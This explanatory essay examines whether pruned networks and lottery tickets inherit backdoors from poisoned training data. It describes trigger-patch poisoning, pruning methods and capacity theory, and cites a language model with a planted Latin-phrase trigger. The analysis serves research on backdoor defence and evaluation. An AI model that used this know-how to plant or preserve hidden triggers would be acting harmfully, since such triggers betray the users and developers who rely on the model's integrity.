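# Do lottery tickets and sparse networks inherit backdoors from poisoned training data?

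## Backdoors, pruning, and three ways a sparse network can acquire a backdoor

A neural network computes its outputs using numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives the right output on a collection of examples. Someone who can slip altered examples into that collection can plant a backdoor, or trojan, which is a behaviour that the network learns from those examples and shows only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Engineers often make networks sparse, meaning that most of the weights are zero, to save memory and, on hardware that exploits the zeros, computation. Making a backdoored network sparse might preserve, weaken or strengthen the backdoor, and a network that is sparse from the first training step might or might not resist the attack. The outcome depends on how the network became sparse and which data it saw along the way,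 so an experiment that doesn't control both is hard to interpret.

### The attack and how to measure it

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network and then checks the result on their own test data. To avoid rejection, the attacker has to keep accuracy high on ordinary inputs while changing the output whenever the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, where the trigger was a small mark in the corner, and with street signs, where it was something like a yellow Post-it note. The street-sign network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images. Their attacker could tamper with any part of training, but altering the data is usually enough to plant a backdoor.

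CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Suppose an attacker picks 500 of them at random, pastes a white patch into the corner of each, and changes all 500 labels to "truck". *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) and most other work call the share of altered examples the poisoning rate, which here is 1%. A network that trains on this set learns to recognise trucks in the normal way, but it also learns to associate the white patch with the "truck" label. It classifies a photograph of a frog correctly until the patch is added, and then classifies it as a truck.

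Clean accuracy is the network's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the network does what the attacker wants. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested several simple classifiers and found an ASR between 0.967 and 1.000 in every backdoor condition. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.0115 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 0.033 on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), so a user who looked only at clean accuracy would have noticed very little.

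Papers calculate attack success rate (ASR) differently. *BITE* (2022) computes it only over test inputs whose true class differs from the attacker's target class, whereas *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides by the total number of test samples. If triggered images from the target class are included and counted as successes, a perfectly accurate network trained only on clean data scores 10% on a balanced ten-class test. This hardly affects how to interpret an ASR of 98%, but it matters a good deal when a paper reports that pruning reduced ASR to 12%.

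### Iterative magnitude pruning

Pruning means setting some of a network's weights to zero and keeping them there. The mask m has a 0 for each weight that is removed and a 1 for each that is kept, so a pruned network has weights m ⊙ w, the entry-by-entry product of the mask and the weights w. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero, so a network at 90% sparsity keeps one weight in ten.

A pruned network usually works well if it keeps its trained weights, but training the same sparse network from scratch is harder. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large, randomly initialized network nevertheless contains a small subnetwork that can be trained alone to about the same accuracy as the full network, in no more steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket and used iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) to find one.

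1. Give the full network random initial weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values, typically 20% of them, and record the removals in the mask.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved initial value.
5. Go back to step 2 with the masked network. When it is sparse enough, train it one last time and measure its accuracy.

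The reset in step 4 makes the result a claim about tickets, because only the mask and the initial values, which were set before any training, pass from one round to the next. The specific initial values matter. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights, a small MNIST network with 21% of its weights left took about 2.5 times as long to reach its best validation loss and ended half a percentage point less accurate.

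Resetting to initialization fails on larger networks. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that in standard image networks the resulting subnetworks did no better than randomly chosen ones. They fixed this with rewinding, in which step 4 returns the surviving weights to their values at some early training step k. For ResNet-20, a small image classifier, k = 500 out of 63,000 steps was enough. The much larger ResNet-50 needed about five passes through the data. Strictly, these rewound subnetworks have not won an initialization lottery, and the 2019 paper does not call them "winning", but both versions are still called lottery tickets.

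If each round of pruning removes 20% of the remaining weights, 0.8ⁿ of the original weights remain after n rounds. Ten rounds leave 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 10.7% and twenty leave 0.8²⁰ ≈ 1.2%. Halving the network takes a little over three rounds. Each round includes a complete training run, so a ticket with 10.7% of its weights takes eleven training runs, including the final one.

Other methods reach a sparse network more cheaply.

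**One-shot magnitude pruning** removes the weights with the smallest magnitudes from a trained network in a single step. When the aim is a smaller model for deployment, the remaining weights normally keep their trained values, sometimes with a little further training to recover lost accuracy.

**Pruning at initialization** fixes the mask before training, then trains only the remaining weights. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compares several such methods, including SNIP, which scores weights using a sample of the training data, and SynFlow, which uses no data.

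**Dynamic sparse training** keeps the network sparse throughout, but drops some connections and grows others at regular intervals. The two methods most relevant below, SET and RigL, both drop the connections with the smallest weights. SET grows new ones at random, while RigL, introduced in *Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019), grows them where the training signal is strongest.

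### Kept weights, the mask, or the data again

A sparse network can acquire a backdoor through the weights it keeps after pruning, through the pruning mask, or by learning it anew from poisoned data.

**Weight inheritance** is the obvious route in one-shot pruning. The full network learned to classify images with a white patch as trucks, and the weights that encode this were large enough to survive pruning. Some variants of IMP work the same way. Learning-rate rewinding, which *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes alongside the original procedure, resets only the training schedule and keeps the trained weights.

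Ordinary rewinding can restore weights that have already been trained on poisoned data. In the ResNet-20 experiments, each training step used 128 images, so the network gets through all 50,000 after 391 steps. By a rewind point at step 500, it has therefore seen each of the 500 patched photographs at least once. Whether one exposure leaves a usable trace still has to be measured. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (Paul, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) varied the data in those first few hundred steps. With 10% or 50% of the labels randomized in this phase, early training on all the data gave worse tickets than early training on the easiest examples alone. So bad labels before the rewind point can lower the final network's accuracy, though the study did not test a backdoor trigger.

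In **mask inheritance**, the backdoor would pass through the pruning mask alone. The mask contains only ones and zeros, not weight values, but training on poisoned data determined their pattern, so the pattern might preserve the link between the trigger patch and the label "truck".

Masks can carry some learned behaviour. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found masks that turn an untrained random network into a classifier with 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, without changing any surviving weight. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) reports a similar effect in a very small network, where applying the final mask to the early weights creates many of the weight patterns that encode features by deleting the weights around them.

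It is less clear how specific this information is. Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, argue that tickets retrain to the same region of solutions that the full network had already found. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, reach a compatible conclusion, that the mask gives the rewound network information about which low-dimensional slice of weight space still contains good solutions close to the previous one. If the previous solution had a backdoor, a ticket that returns towards it might reacquire the backdoor. However, Morcos, Paganini and colleagues (2019), in *One ticket to win them all*, found that tickets from one image dataset often worked nearly as well on another, which suggests that much of what they carry is generic to natural images, unlike a backdoor trigger such as a corner patch.

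I can say only that mask inheritance is possible. It probably works only with the original initial weights, since the ticket already loses some of its ordinary accuracy when its weights are reinitialized.

The case is even weaker for pruning at initialization. Frankle and colleagues randomly shuffled the masks of SNIP and similar methods within each layer, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Since the individual entries of such a mask make no difference to accuracy, the mask is unlikely to encode a trigger.

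**Relearning** is the most ordinary explanation, and in most experiments it is the first to rule out. Standard IMP trains on the same dataset in every round. If that dataset contains the 500 patched photographs, the final ticket's last training run includes them again, about 160 times each on the ResNet-20 schedule. A ticket with an ASR of 98% may have learned the whole backdoor in that run, and would have learned it just as well with a mask from clean data. A backdoor in the final ticket is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the mask carried any part of it.

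Relearning can fail if the network is too sparse to fit the poisoned examples. Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise* that the most accurate pruned networks no longer fit all of their partly random training labels. That result does not transfer directly to backdoors, because a network has to memorize random labels one at a time, while 500 patched images share a single rule.

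### A two-by-two test

Separating the effect of the mask from the effect of the retraining data takes four experiments. An experimenter finds one mask on clean data and another on poisoned data, then retrains the network with each mask once on clean data and once on poisoned data, starting from the same initial weights every time.

| | Retrain on clean data | Retrain on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
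| **Mask from clean data** | No poison anywhere. ASR gives the baseline. | ASR shows whether a network this sparse can learn the backdoor from the data alone. |
| **Mask from poisoned data** | ASR above the baseline is evidence that the mask carried the backdoor. | Standard IMP on a poisoned dataset. A high ASR can come from the mask, the data or both. |

Morcos and colleagues used the same setup for a different purpose, finding the ticket on one dataset and training it on another. In the backdoor version, the two datasets differ only in the poisoned examples.

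The bottom-left cell is the informative one, but only if the weights are reset all the way to initialization. If they are rewound to step 500 of a poisoned run, a high ASR could equally come from the early weights. A full reset works on small networks, and Maene and colleagues showed that a more stable training method makes it work on large ones.

A low ASR in that cell is also ambiguous, because clean retraining can remove a backdoor that the mask did carry. Chen and colleagues make a similar objection to fine-tuning a pruned network on clean data, which they say hides the effect of the pruning itself. One way to address this is to measure ASR before retraining as well, with the mask applied to the untrained weights, as Zhou and colleagues did for accuracy.

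The right-hand column is subject to a ceiling effect. If the clean mask already reaches 98% after poisoned retraining, the poisoned mask can score at most two points higher. Any difference between the masks would be easier to see if the poisoning rate were low enough that the clean mask learned the backdoor only partly, or if the comparison measured how many training steps each mask needs to learn it.

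### Two controls

Even the full grid can give misleading results without a random mask of equal sparsity for comparison, because almost any mask works at moderate sparsity. Frankle and colleagues found in 2019 that random masks matched the full accuracy of VGG-16, a large image network, as long as more than 16.8% of the weights remained, a level that IMP reaches after eight rounds. If a network with a random mask learns the backdoor equally well from the same data, the choice of connections does not explain the backdoor.

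The random mask should also remove the same share of each layer as the real one. IMP tends to prune the first layer less, which makes sense because that layer can be very small. Morcos and colleagues point out that the first layer of VGG19 has only 1,792 weights, so removing 99% of them would leave 18. A random mask that prunes all layers equally might remove the backdoor only because it has damaged the network too badly to work. One mask of each kind is also too few, because masks change with the order of the training data even when the initial weights are identical, as *Probabilistic fine-tuning of pruning masks and PAC-Bayes self-bounded learning* (2021) shows.

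The other control is the rate at which the network classifies unpatched test images from the other nine classes as the attacker's class, "truck". A network so sparse that it classifies every image as a truck has an ASR of 100% but no backdoor, because the patch makes no difference. If the rate on unpatched images is also 100%, the apparent attack is an artefact. This control matters most at extreme sparsity, where clean accuracy is near chance and a high ASR looks most dramatic.

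A trigger can also push a clean network towards the target class. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), the triggers were perturbations designed to resemble the target class. Classifiers trained without poisoned data predicted the attacker's target class on 41% to 76% of triggered inputs, compared with 82% to 97% after poisoning. A plain white patch should have a much smaller effect, and the top-left cell of the grid will show how large it is. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposes reporting the difference between the poisoned and the clean model's ASR on the same triggered test set. For sparse networks, the clean model has to be equally sparse, because otherwise the difference would include the effect of pruning itself.

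## Does less capacity protect? A theory and a three-weight example

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a model's spare capacity exactly and proves how backdoors depend on it. Its results guarantee protection only when no spare capacity is left. They therefore give limited support to the idea that sparse networks resist backdoors because a network that has lost nine tenths of its weights has less room to store a rule about white patches.

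### What the attacker has to achieve

Manoj and Blum consider two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Inputs come from a distribution D, and a true classifier h* gives each one its correct label. The learner picks a classifier from a fixed collection H, such as all the functions one network can compute with different weights. H contains h*, so the learner could pick a perfect classifier.

The trigger is a patch function, which takes an input and returns an altered one. The patch may be visible, but it must not change the correct label, so h*(patch(x)) = h*(x) for essentially every x that D produces. For example, the patch could add a white square to the corner of a frog photograph, because the correct label would still be "frog". It could not replace the frog with a photograph of a truck, because the correct label would then be "truck".

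The attacker picks a target label t, a patch and a number m. They draw m inputs whose true label is not t, patch them, label them t and add them to the training set. For the attack to succeed, some classifier in H must classify all the training data correctly, both clean and poisoned. The learner must also, with high probability, choose a classifier that gives the label t to nearly all patched inputs from the other class. Both conditions must hold however many clean examples the learner collects.

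The learner in these theorems uses empirical risk minimization: it outputs a classifier from H that makes the fewest errors on the training set. Given enough clean examples, such a classifier will also make few errors on new clean inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything extra to keep clean accuracy high.

### Memorization capacity

Clean data never include a frog with the white square, so they place no direct constraint on how a classifier labels one. Memorization capacity measures how much freedom of this kind H has. It is the largest k for which there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ such that, for every way of assigning them labels b₁, …, bₖ, H contains a classifier ĥ with two properties:

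- ĥ(x) = bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ
- ĥ(x) = h*(x) with probability 1 when x comes from D

For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those the attacker can produce. Each permitted patch gives one such set, which contains all the patched inputs from the non-target class. If the capacity for these sets is at least 1, then for some permitted patch, H contains two perfect classifiers, one that labels patched frogs "frog" and one that labels them "truck". Both classify clean data correctly, so more clean data cannot rule out either one.

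Manoj and Blum prove that a capacity of at least 1 is enough for an attack. The number of poisoned examples that suffices is proportional to (VC(H) + log(1/δ))/ε, where ε is the share of patched inputs that the attack may miss and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The VC dimension VC(H) is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way, and the memorization capacity cannot exceed it. The formula does not include the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can be arbitrarily small if the absolute number of poisoned examples is large enough. With a capacity of k, the attacker can plant k backdoors at once, each with a different patch.

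They also prove the converse, that no attack can meet the goal when the capacity is zero. Suppose an attack succeeds. If clean data land in the set of patched inputs with positive probability, a classifier that labels the set t makes errors on clean data, which contradicts the attacker's goal. If clean data land there with probability zero, the backdoored classifier agrees with h* on clean data while labeling the set t. Since h* gives the set the other label, both labels are available, so the capacity is at least 1.

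### Spare directions

The simplest vulnerable case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds the results and returns the sign of the total. Suppose the clean data occupy only s of the d dimensions, and the attacker's patch shifts an input along one of the unused directions. Every clean input is zero in that direction, so its weight can take any value without changing any clean prediction.

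Manoj and Blum's proof uses that freedom. Let R be the largest absolute score that the true classifier gives to a clean training input, and let the patch shift an input by η along the spare direction. The backdoored classifier keeps all the true weights and adds a weight of size 2R/η in that direction. Patching an input then moves its score by 2R towards the target label, which outweighs the score of any clean training input. Each spare direction can hold its own trigger, so the capacity is at least d − s. The attacker may not need to know where the data lie, because a random direction works with high probability if d is large enough relative to s.

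Real images seldom have a direction with no variation, but later theory extends the same effect to directions with little variation. According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), the best trigger direction is the one in which clean data vary least, and an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed if they do not vary in that direction at all.

Manoj and Blum also describe a class that is provably safe. Its classifiers are linear with a boundary through the origin, and the data cover a solid convex region, so that every small ball inside the region has positive probability. Any classifier with a different boundary disagrees with h* on some wedge of the region, and clean data fall in every such wedge, so the capacity is zero. This holds for any number of dimensions, so even a classifier with a million weights can be safe if the data leave no gaps.

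Full coverage does not protect richer classes. Manoj and Blum consider functions on the interval from 0 to 1 that can switch between +1 and −1 up to d times. The true function switches only s times. Even if the data cover the whole interval evenly, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because changing the label at a single point uses two switches and clean data hit any particular point with probability zero.

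### What a mask does to capacity

Manoj and Blum did not study pruning, but their definition of capacity can be applied to it. A masked network is the full network with some weights held at zero, so the functions it can compute under mask m, Hₘ, are a subset of the full network's functions, H. Suppose Hₘ still contains h*, and the data and permitted patches stay the same. If Hₘ can label some sets freely, H can label them freely with the same classifiers, so the capacity of Hₘ cannot be larger than that of H.

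So pruning can't add capacity, but removing most of it may not prevent a backdoor. Take a linear classifier with 10,000 features, of which clean data use 1,000. Its capacity is at least 9,000. A mask that keeps the 1,000 useful weights and ten of the others has a sparsity of 89.9%, but it leaves a capacity of at least 10, and an attacker needs only 1. Pruning may even reduce the number of poisoned examples that is enough for the attack. That number grows with the VC dimension, and pruning restricts the classifier to a subset of H, which cannot have a larger VC dimension than H.

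An attacker who chose the trigger before pruning is in a weaker position than one who can choose it after seeing the mask. If the trigger uses a single spare feature and the mask removes the weight on that feature, the capacity for that trigger is zero, even though other triggers would still work.

How the mask was chosen also matters. The theorems apply when H is fixed before any data arrive, as it is when the mask is drawn at random at initialization. IMP chooses its mask by training, so an attacker who poisons the training data has some influence over which weights survive. The relevant class is then every network with the permitted number of weights, whichever weights those are, and it can have more capacity than the class defined by any single mask.

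The theorems have other limits that affect sparse networks in particular. The attacker's goal requires a classifier with no training errors, so zero capacity does not rule out an attack that lowers clean accuracy by a percentage point, which many attackers would accept. The theorems also do not apply if pruning is so severe that Hₘ no longer contains h*. This matters because in some heavily pruned networks the backdoor still works after clean accuracy has fallen.

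If no classifier in Hₘ is both perfect on clean data and fully backdoored, gradient descent cannot find one either, so that part of the theory does not depend on the training method. The positive result is much weaker for deep networks. It shows that empirical risk minimization will produce a backdoor given enough poisoned examples, but not which of many possible solutions gradient descent reaches, or how quickly. Manoj and Blum note that VC-dimension arguments do not explain why neural networks generalize, so their formula is a poor guide to how many images an attacker would need to poison.

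### Three weights

The following example is an illustration, small enough to work out by hand. A linear classifier has three features and no constant term:

- Feature 1 equals the true label, +1 or −1.
- Feature 2 is c if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, where c is a positive number.
- Feature 3 is always 0.

The attacker's target label is +1. The clean training inputs are (1, 0, 0), labelled +1, and (−1, 0, 0), labelled −1. A poisoned input is (−1, c, 0), labelled +1. In Manoj and Blum's terms, the clean data occupy one of three dimensions, so the full classifier has a capacity of at least 2.

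Suppose the classifier has to fit every example with margin 1, which means a score of at least 1 when the label is +1 and at most −1 when it is −1. The clean examples require w₁ ≥ 1. The poisoned examples require −w₁ + c·w₂ ≥ 1, or w₂ ≥ (1 + w₁)/c. The smallest weights that meet both conditions are

w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2/c, w₃ = 0.

The trigger has to move the score by 2, from −1 to +1, and each unit of weight on feature 2 moves it by c. The required weight is therefore 2/c, which is the proof's 2R/η with R = 1 and η = c.

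Magnitude pruning removes the third weight first, which changes nothing. It next removes the clean weight if c is below 2 and the trigger weight if c is above 2. With a faint trigger, say c = 1, the clean weight is 1 and the trigger weight is 2, so pruning removes the clean weight. The remaining classifier scores every clean input 0, so it cannot distinguish the classes, but it still scores every triggered input 2 and labels it +1. With a strong trigger, say c = 4, the trigger weight is only 0.5, so pruning removes it. The remaining classifier labels every clean input correctly and has an ASR of zero.

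So the fainter trigger makes the backdoor harder to prune. A small input needs a large weight to have the same effect, and magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, regardless of their inputs.

Theory for more realistic linear models agrees with this only for strong triggers. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights, trained on noisy data with many dimensions. For squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the class difference, the learned weight along the trigger direction is close to Aα/(B + Cα²), where α is the strength of the trigger in training and A, B and C are positive constants. For large α, the weight falls roughly as 1/α, like 2/c. As α approaches zero, so does the weight, because the penalty on a very large weight would outweigh the loss from misfitting a few poisoned examples. The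 weight is therefore largest for a trigger of intermediate strength. The three-weight classifier has to fit every example, however large the weights must be, so it exaggerates how well the faintest triggers survive.

Flynn and colleagues saw a similar peak in a ResNet-18 trained to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the training set poisoned by a 2×2-pixel corner patch. They varied the strength of the patch in training, kept it fixed at test time and averaged over 25 runs. ASR rose and then fell as the training patch got stronger. They did not prune the network, so the result supports the relation between trigger strength and what the network learns, but it doesn't show which triggers survive pruning.

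Limiting the size of the weights can protect against a backdoor even where limiting their number does not. Manoj and Blum prove this for linear classifiers. Let γ be the largest margin, measured as a distance, with which any linear classifier separates the clean data. The learner uses only weight vectors of length at most 1/γ, and the attacker's patch moves an input by at most γ. Fitting the poisoned examples with margin 1 requires the patch to raise some score from −1 or below to at least 1, which takes a weight vector of length at least 2/γ, twice the limit. Given enough poisoned examples, the learner therefore cannot fit the training set, and the remaining errors are a sign that something is wrong with the data.

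### The three-weight classifier in the two-by-two grid

We can use the same example to work through all four combinations of mask and retraining data. We assume every retraining run starts from zero weights, poisoned examples are a small minority, and an example's loss is zero once its margin reaches 1.

The full classifier learns the weights (1, 0, 0) on clean data, so a mask that keeps one weight keeps the first. On poisoned data it learns (1, 2/c, 0), so a mask that keeps two weights keeps the first two.

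| | Retrain on clean data | Retrain on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| **Mask from clean data, keeps weight 1** | Weights (1, 0, 0), ASR 0% | Weights (1, 0, 0), ASR 0% |
| **Mask from poisoned data, keeps weights 1 and 2** | Weights (1, 0, 0), ASR 0% | Weights (1, 2/c, 0), ASR 100% |

In the top row, the masked classifier cannot use feature 2, so a poisoned example is indistinguishable from a clean example of class −1 with the wrong label. Correctly labelled examples far outnumber these, so the poison acts as a little label noise and the classifier never fits it. This is a case of zero capacity because the masked class contains the true classifier and no other that agrees with it on clean data.

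The bottom right cell is plain relearning, since the mask leaves both weights available.

In the bottom left cell, the mask keeps the trigger weight, but the mask alone does not carry the backdoor. The gradient for a weight in a linear classifier is proportional to the value of its feature. Feature 2 is zero in every clean example, so the trigger weight receives no gradient and stays at zero.

Rewinding can change this result. Suppose the weights return to an early point of the poisoned run instead of to zero, and the trigger weight at that point is already r. Clean retraining brings the first weight to 1 and leaves the trigger weight at r, so a triggered input from class −1 scores −1 + c·r. The backdoor survives through this inherited weight if r is greater than 1/c, half its fully trained value. With c = 1, the ASR is 100% for r = 1.5 and zero for r = 0.5.

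Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, eventually removes the inherited backdoor. The clean examples keep restoring the first weight to about 1, but nothing restores the trigger weight. If each step shrinks it by 0.1%, it falls from 1.5 to below the threshold of 1 after about 405 steps. The backdoor would therefore still be present in an experiment that stops at step 300, but not in one that runs to step 1,000.

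The table doesn't compare the masks fairly, because its two rows have different sparsities. If the clean mask also keeps two weights, it keeps the first and either the second or the third, which are tied at zero. If the tie is broken at random, the clean mask keeps the trigger feature half the time, and the network can then relearn the backdoor. The poisoned mask keeps the trigger feature every time. In this example, then, the poisoned mask carries no backdoor by itself, but it makes the backdoor more likely to return when the network is retrained on poisoned data. If both masks keep only one weight and c is below 2, the poisoned mask keeps only the trigger weight. Retraining on poisoned data then gives an ASR of 100% and no ability to classify clean inputs.

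### When the trigger shares features

The example works because the trigger has its own weight, which clean inputs never use. In a deep image network, early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and the units that respond to a white square in the corner may also respond to white lettering on a truck. A trigger that relies on those units needs no spare direction in the weights, and a mask cannot remove it without also damaging ordinary recognition.

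In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) solved a small model with a trainable feature. Its output is a linear score plus β times the square of the feature. If the feature's direction is perpendicular to the trigger, β is exactly zero and the feature cannot detect the trigger, much as in the top row of the table. If the two overlap and the trigger is unrelated to the class difference, poisoned data make β nonzero, which creates a trigger detector that the clean model lacked. When they trained all the parameters by gradient descent, the overlap between feature and trigger ended up at 0.6 to 0.95 of its maximum.

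This detector makes the attack easier. In the purely linear model, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples needs a trigger ten times as strong to compensate, while with the learned feature a trigger about three times as strong is enough. On simulated data with the means and covariances of two MNIST digits and 1% of one class poisoned, the same trigger had an ASR of 0.97 with the learned feature and 0.15 in the linear model. Memorization capacity does not reflect this difference because it measures only whether a backdoor is possible, not how strong the trigger has to be.

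The overlap need not be large. Seddik and Seddik estimate that the detector becomes the easier route for the attacker once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, where π is the poisoned share of the class. If 1% of the class is poisoned, that threshold is about a third of the maximum. A mask might therefore have to remove every feature with a moderate overlap to stop a network from detecting the trigger, and in a deep network, clean inputs are likely to depend on some of those features.

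Language models provide direct evidence of sharing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless backdoor during its initial training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. In the middle of the network, the trigger's signal travels in a subspace separate from the one the model uses to track natural language, but the final layer processes it in the same way as the signal from real French. *LLM Forensics* (2026) cites a related finding by Lasnier and colleagues that such triggers co-opt existing language components across models of different sizes. Switching the output to French naturally involves the model's existing machinery for French, so these results may not carry over to a patch that changes an image label.

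This kind of partial sharing would change the bottom left cell of the grid. Clean retraining would still give no gradient to connections that only the trigger uses, but it would train the shared ones, because ordinary inputs use them too. In the Gaperon case, clean French text could restore the last part of the trigger's route to the output. The backdoor would then work again if the mask and the rewound weights had preserved enough of the earlier part. Clean retraining could just as well change the shared connections until the trigger no longer has any effect.

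## Early-bird tickets trained on poisoned images

In *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained lottery tickets on poisoned images and concluded that tickets are as vulnerable to backdoors as dense networks. Their attack success rates support this only for tickets that are retrained on the poisoned images.

The setting is federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model on their own data and send a server their updates instead of the data. Sparse tickets suit federated learning because they reduce what each device must compute and send. But a single malicious device can try to train a backdoor into the shared model.

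The experiments used two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. The trigger was a 4×4-pixel patch, covering 16 of an image's 1,024 pixels. The poisoning rate was 5%, or 2,500 images in a full training set of 50,000.

### How to find a ticket early

IMP needs a full training run for every round of pruning, which is too much computation for a phone. You, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Drawing early-bird tickets* that a useful mask is often available long before training ends. They took masks from VGG16 and a 101-layer residual network at different points of a 160-epoch run (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Masks from as early as epoch 20 gave tickets that retrained to high accuracy, and some did better than masks from the end of the run. Yin and colleagues used this method.

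It removes whole channels instead of single weights. A channel is one of the feature maps that a layer computes, and the network multiplies each one by a learned scaling factor. The method works as follows:

1. Train the dense network for one epoch.
2. Mark the channels with the smallest scaling factors for removal, up to the chosen share. This gives a mask with one entry per channel.
3. Count the channels on which this mask differs from the previous epoch's mask.
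4. Stop when the last five of these distances, after normalization, are all below a threshold, 0.1 by default. The current mask defines the early-bird ticket.
5. Retrain the ticket.

Yin and colleagues removed 30, 50 or 70% of the channels. The share of weights removed is larger, because each weight connects a channel in one layer to a channel in the next. If both layers lose 70% of their channels, 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the weights between them remain. VGG16 has about 14.7 million convolutional weights, so uniform pruning at that rate would leave about 1.3 million, which is still plenty to encode one rule about a patch.

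An early-bird ticket normally keeps its partly trained weights. If the search on a poisoned dataset stops at epoch 20, the network has already seen every patched image 20 times, so the ticket could inherit a backdoor through its weights as well as its mask. Haoran You and colleagues compared keeping these weights with drawing new random ones before retraining. For VGG16 on CIFAR-100 with half the channels removed, accuracy was 71.28% with the inherited weights and 69.66% with new ones. On CIFAR-10 with 70% removed, both reached 92.71%. Keeping the early weights therefore sometimes improves ordinary accuracy slightly, but the researchers did not measure how it affects a trigger.

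### High ASR after poisoned retraining

On CIFAR-10, VGG16 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.59% with all its channels and 96.69% with 70% of them removed. On CIFAR-100, removing 70% of the channels raised the ASR from 87.50% to 90.59% and lowered clean accuracy from 69.97% to 63.00%.

Yin and colleagues measured ASR and clean accuracy on different networks, though. They retrained the tickets on poisoned data to measure ASR, and on clean data to measure clean accuracy. An attacker needs one model that scores high on both, and a backdoored model with an ASR of 90.59% might have a clean accuracy above or below 63.00%.

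All the ASR results belong in the bottom right cell of the two-by-two grid, where both the mask and the retraining data are poisoned, so relearning the backdoor during retraining is enough to explain them. The experiment shows that a network with 70% of its channels removed can still learn the backdoor, which rules out protection from sparsity at these levels. It doesn't show that the ticket inherited anything.

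To measure clean accuracy, Yin and colleagues retrained tickets from the poisoned search on clean data (the bottom left cell). Running the triggered test images through those same networks could have shown whether the tickets inherited the backdoor, but Yin and colleagues do not report that ASR.

With no channels removed, VGG16 on CIFAR-100 reached 72.04% clean accuracy in the benign condition and 69.97% in the backdoor condition, both after clean retraining. A mask that keeps every channel carries no information, so it can't explain the two-point gap. The network may have kept its partly trained weights from the poisoned search, as it would under the standard early-bird method. In that case, a high ASR in the bottom left cell would not have shown that the mask alone carried the backdoor. The gap may instead be ordinary variation between runs, which would make the three-point rise in ASR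 on CIFAR-100 too small to count as evidence that pruning strengthens a backdoor.

CIFAR-10 also left little room for the backdoor to strengthen, because the dense network's ASR was already within 4.41 points of the maximum. The safest conclusion from both datasets is that ASR didn't fall.

### Comparing clean and poisoned masks

Yin and colleagues also compared masks found on clean data with masks found on poisoned data, using the same random seeds. The similarity ranged from 58% to 80%, compared with 100% for two clean masks. They took the difference as evidence that the backdoor attack changes the ticket's structure.

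However, the 100% baseline is guaranteed, because two runs with the same seeds, data and starting weights give the same mask. The comparison needs a baseline that measures how much two masks differ when something harmless has changed.

The opposite reference point is the similarity of two unrelated masks. Suppose each mask removes a share p of the channels at random. Both masks remove a given channel with probability p² and both keep it with probability (1 − p)², so the expected agreement is

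p² + (1 − p)².

| Channels removed | Both remove | Both keep | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 49% | 58% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 58% |

For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 70% of the channels removed, the measured similarity between the clean and poisoned masks was 58.25%, almost exactly what chance predicts for two random masks. ResNet18 has roughly 4,000 channels, so the agreement between random masks would typically vary by about 0.7 percentage points.

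Even the highest similarity, 80%, is lower on this scale. It is 52% of the way from chance to perfect agreement if chance is 58%, and 60% of the way if chance is 50%.

The calculation assumes that similarity is the share of channels on which the masks agree, counting both kept and removed channels, which matches the mask distance of You and colleagues. It also assumes that the two masks are independent and that every channel is equally likely to be removed. The last assumption is probably wrong, because pruning usually removes more from some layers than from others.

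Two masks agree more often by chance when layers are pruned at different rates. If both masks remove the same share of each layer but choose the channels within it at random, the expected agreement rises by twice the variance of the layer shares, weighted by the number of channels. For example, if half of a network's channels are in layers that lose 95% of their channels and half are in layers that lose 45%, the overall rate is still 70%, but the chance agreement is 70.5% instead of 58%. The simple formula therefore tends to make the masks look more related than they are, and some of the similarities above 58% may come only from shared layer proportions.

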